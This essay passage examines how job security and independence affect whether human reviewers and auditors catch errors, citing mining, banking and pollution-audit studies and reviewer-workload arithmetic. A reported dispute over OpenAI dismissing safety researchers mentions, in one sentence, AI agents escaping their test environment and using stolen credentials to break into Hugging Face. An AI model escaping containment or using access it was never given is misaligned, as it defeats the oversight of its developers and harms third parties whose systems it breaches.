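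Suppose a machine gets 50 decisions wrong. A reviewer without job protection looks carefully and notices 40 of the errors, but corrects only 20 because each correction irritates the boss. The catch rate is 40%. A protected reviewer looks less carefully and notices 30, but corrects them all, for a catch rate of 60%. Job protection lowers the catch rate in this example only if it makes the reviewer so careless that they notice fewer than 20 errors.

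Coal mining provides some of the best evidence for the benefits of job security. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), Alison Morantz compared union and nonunion underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as mine size. Union mines had roughly 15% to 30% fewer serious traumatic injuries and 30% to 80% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because the estimate depended heavily on the statistical method.

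Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to fuller reporting of minor injuries, as one would expect if union miners were less afraid to speak up. But unions also provide safety committees and training, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from job security. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s did not find that unions made mines safer.

An explosion at the nonunion Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. Federal investigators concluded that managers had intimidated miners and told them raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. They found that nobody had made a whistleblower complaint about the mine in roughly four years, despite its long record of violations. Federal law already banned retaliation against miners who reported hazards, so legal protection alone had not been enough.

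There is also evidence that job security reduces effort. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) followed more than 800 new employees of a large Italian bank, who gained strong protection against dismissal after about three months. Their absences rose significantly after that. Absence is only a rough guide to how carefully somebody checks a file, but a reviewer who takes more days off because the job is secure may also take less care at work.

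Job insecurity doesn't guarantee effort either. Uber could dismiss test drivers for using their phones, but it rarely checked on them, so the threat was weak. Fear of dismissal makes reviewers careful only if someone is likely to notice when they aren't.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat dealt with both problems. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an honest auditor risked losing customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers randomly selected some of 473 plants for a new system, which assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

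Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether independence or the rechecking mattered more. But the new system removed the plants' power to punish auditors for honest reports and gave auditors a reason to be accurate, without guaranteeing any of them a permanent job.

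When a worker expects the machine to take their job, every fault they find in it is also an argument for keeping them on. They may look harder than usual without inventing any faults, as the third pilot did in United's 1969 trial on the Boeing 737.

A reviewer of automated decisions could also reject correct ones to make the software look bad. If they corrected 40 of the machine's 50 errors but also overturned 60 correct decisions, their catch rate would be 80%, but the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 70. An employer would need to check a sample of the overrides to discover this.

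No known study has measured how job security affects the share of errors that people catch when they review automated decisions. An employer could test this by planting errors in the decisions given to reviewers on permanent and temporary contracts and comparing how many each group catches. Any difference could also reflect experience, because more experienced people are more likely to have permanent jobs.

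### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether an employer has punished somebody for objecting. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report from October 9, gives both sides' accounts of why the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say exactly what the three had done.

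The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was his job, and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

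In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as an excuse to remove a critic. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a policy that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone who criticized it less.

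A rule like the one in the Platform Work Directive would not have decided the case by itself, because the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for doing their jobs. Much would depend on which side had to prove the reason for the dismissals. If OpenAI had to prove it, the company would have to show an independent judge what the investigation found. The judge could examine confidential evidence in private, so OpenAI wouldn't have to publish its secrets.

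A guaranteed number of safety posts would not have protected the three. OpenAI could have dismissed them and met the requirement by hiring three other people. The replacements would also have known that their predecessors had been dismissed.

### Protecting objectors and protecting posts

The table compares what each rule protects.

| Rule | Must the overseer be capable? | Does it protect someone who objects? | Does it protect posts or duties? |
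|---|---|---|---|
| LOADinG Act as passed in 2024 | Yes | Not specifically | Yes |
| New York's amended law since February 2026 | No review requirement | Not specifically | Yes, until July 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | No fixed number |
| Dockworkers' crane rule | Must oversee the whole process if working remotely | Not specifically | One worker per yard crane |

Protecting overseers from punishment for objecting mainly gives them a reason to use their power, while protecting their posts can also give them time to use it. If a company cut its review team from 20 people to two, a ban on retaliation would achieve little, because the remaining two would not have time to read the files. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled without anyone having to punish a reviewer for objecting.

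A fixed number of posts is a crude way to provide that time. If the workload doubles, the same number of people have half as long for each case, and if the machine takes over most of the work, some of them may have nothing useful to do. With a limit on cases per reviewer, the number of reviewers required would rise and fall with the workload. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 cases a week takes about 167 hours and requires roughly five full-time reviewers, while 3,000 cases would require about 14.

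Such a limit would not stop a reviewer from exaggerating the machine's faults to keep the workload high. Protecting the worker's income instead of the post would reduce that temptation, for example through comparable jobs and severance pay like those proposed for railroad firemen in 1963. The employer could then abolish the post once tests showed that review no longer caught errors, and the reviewer would have less to lose by reporting that the machine had improved.
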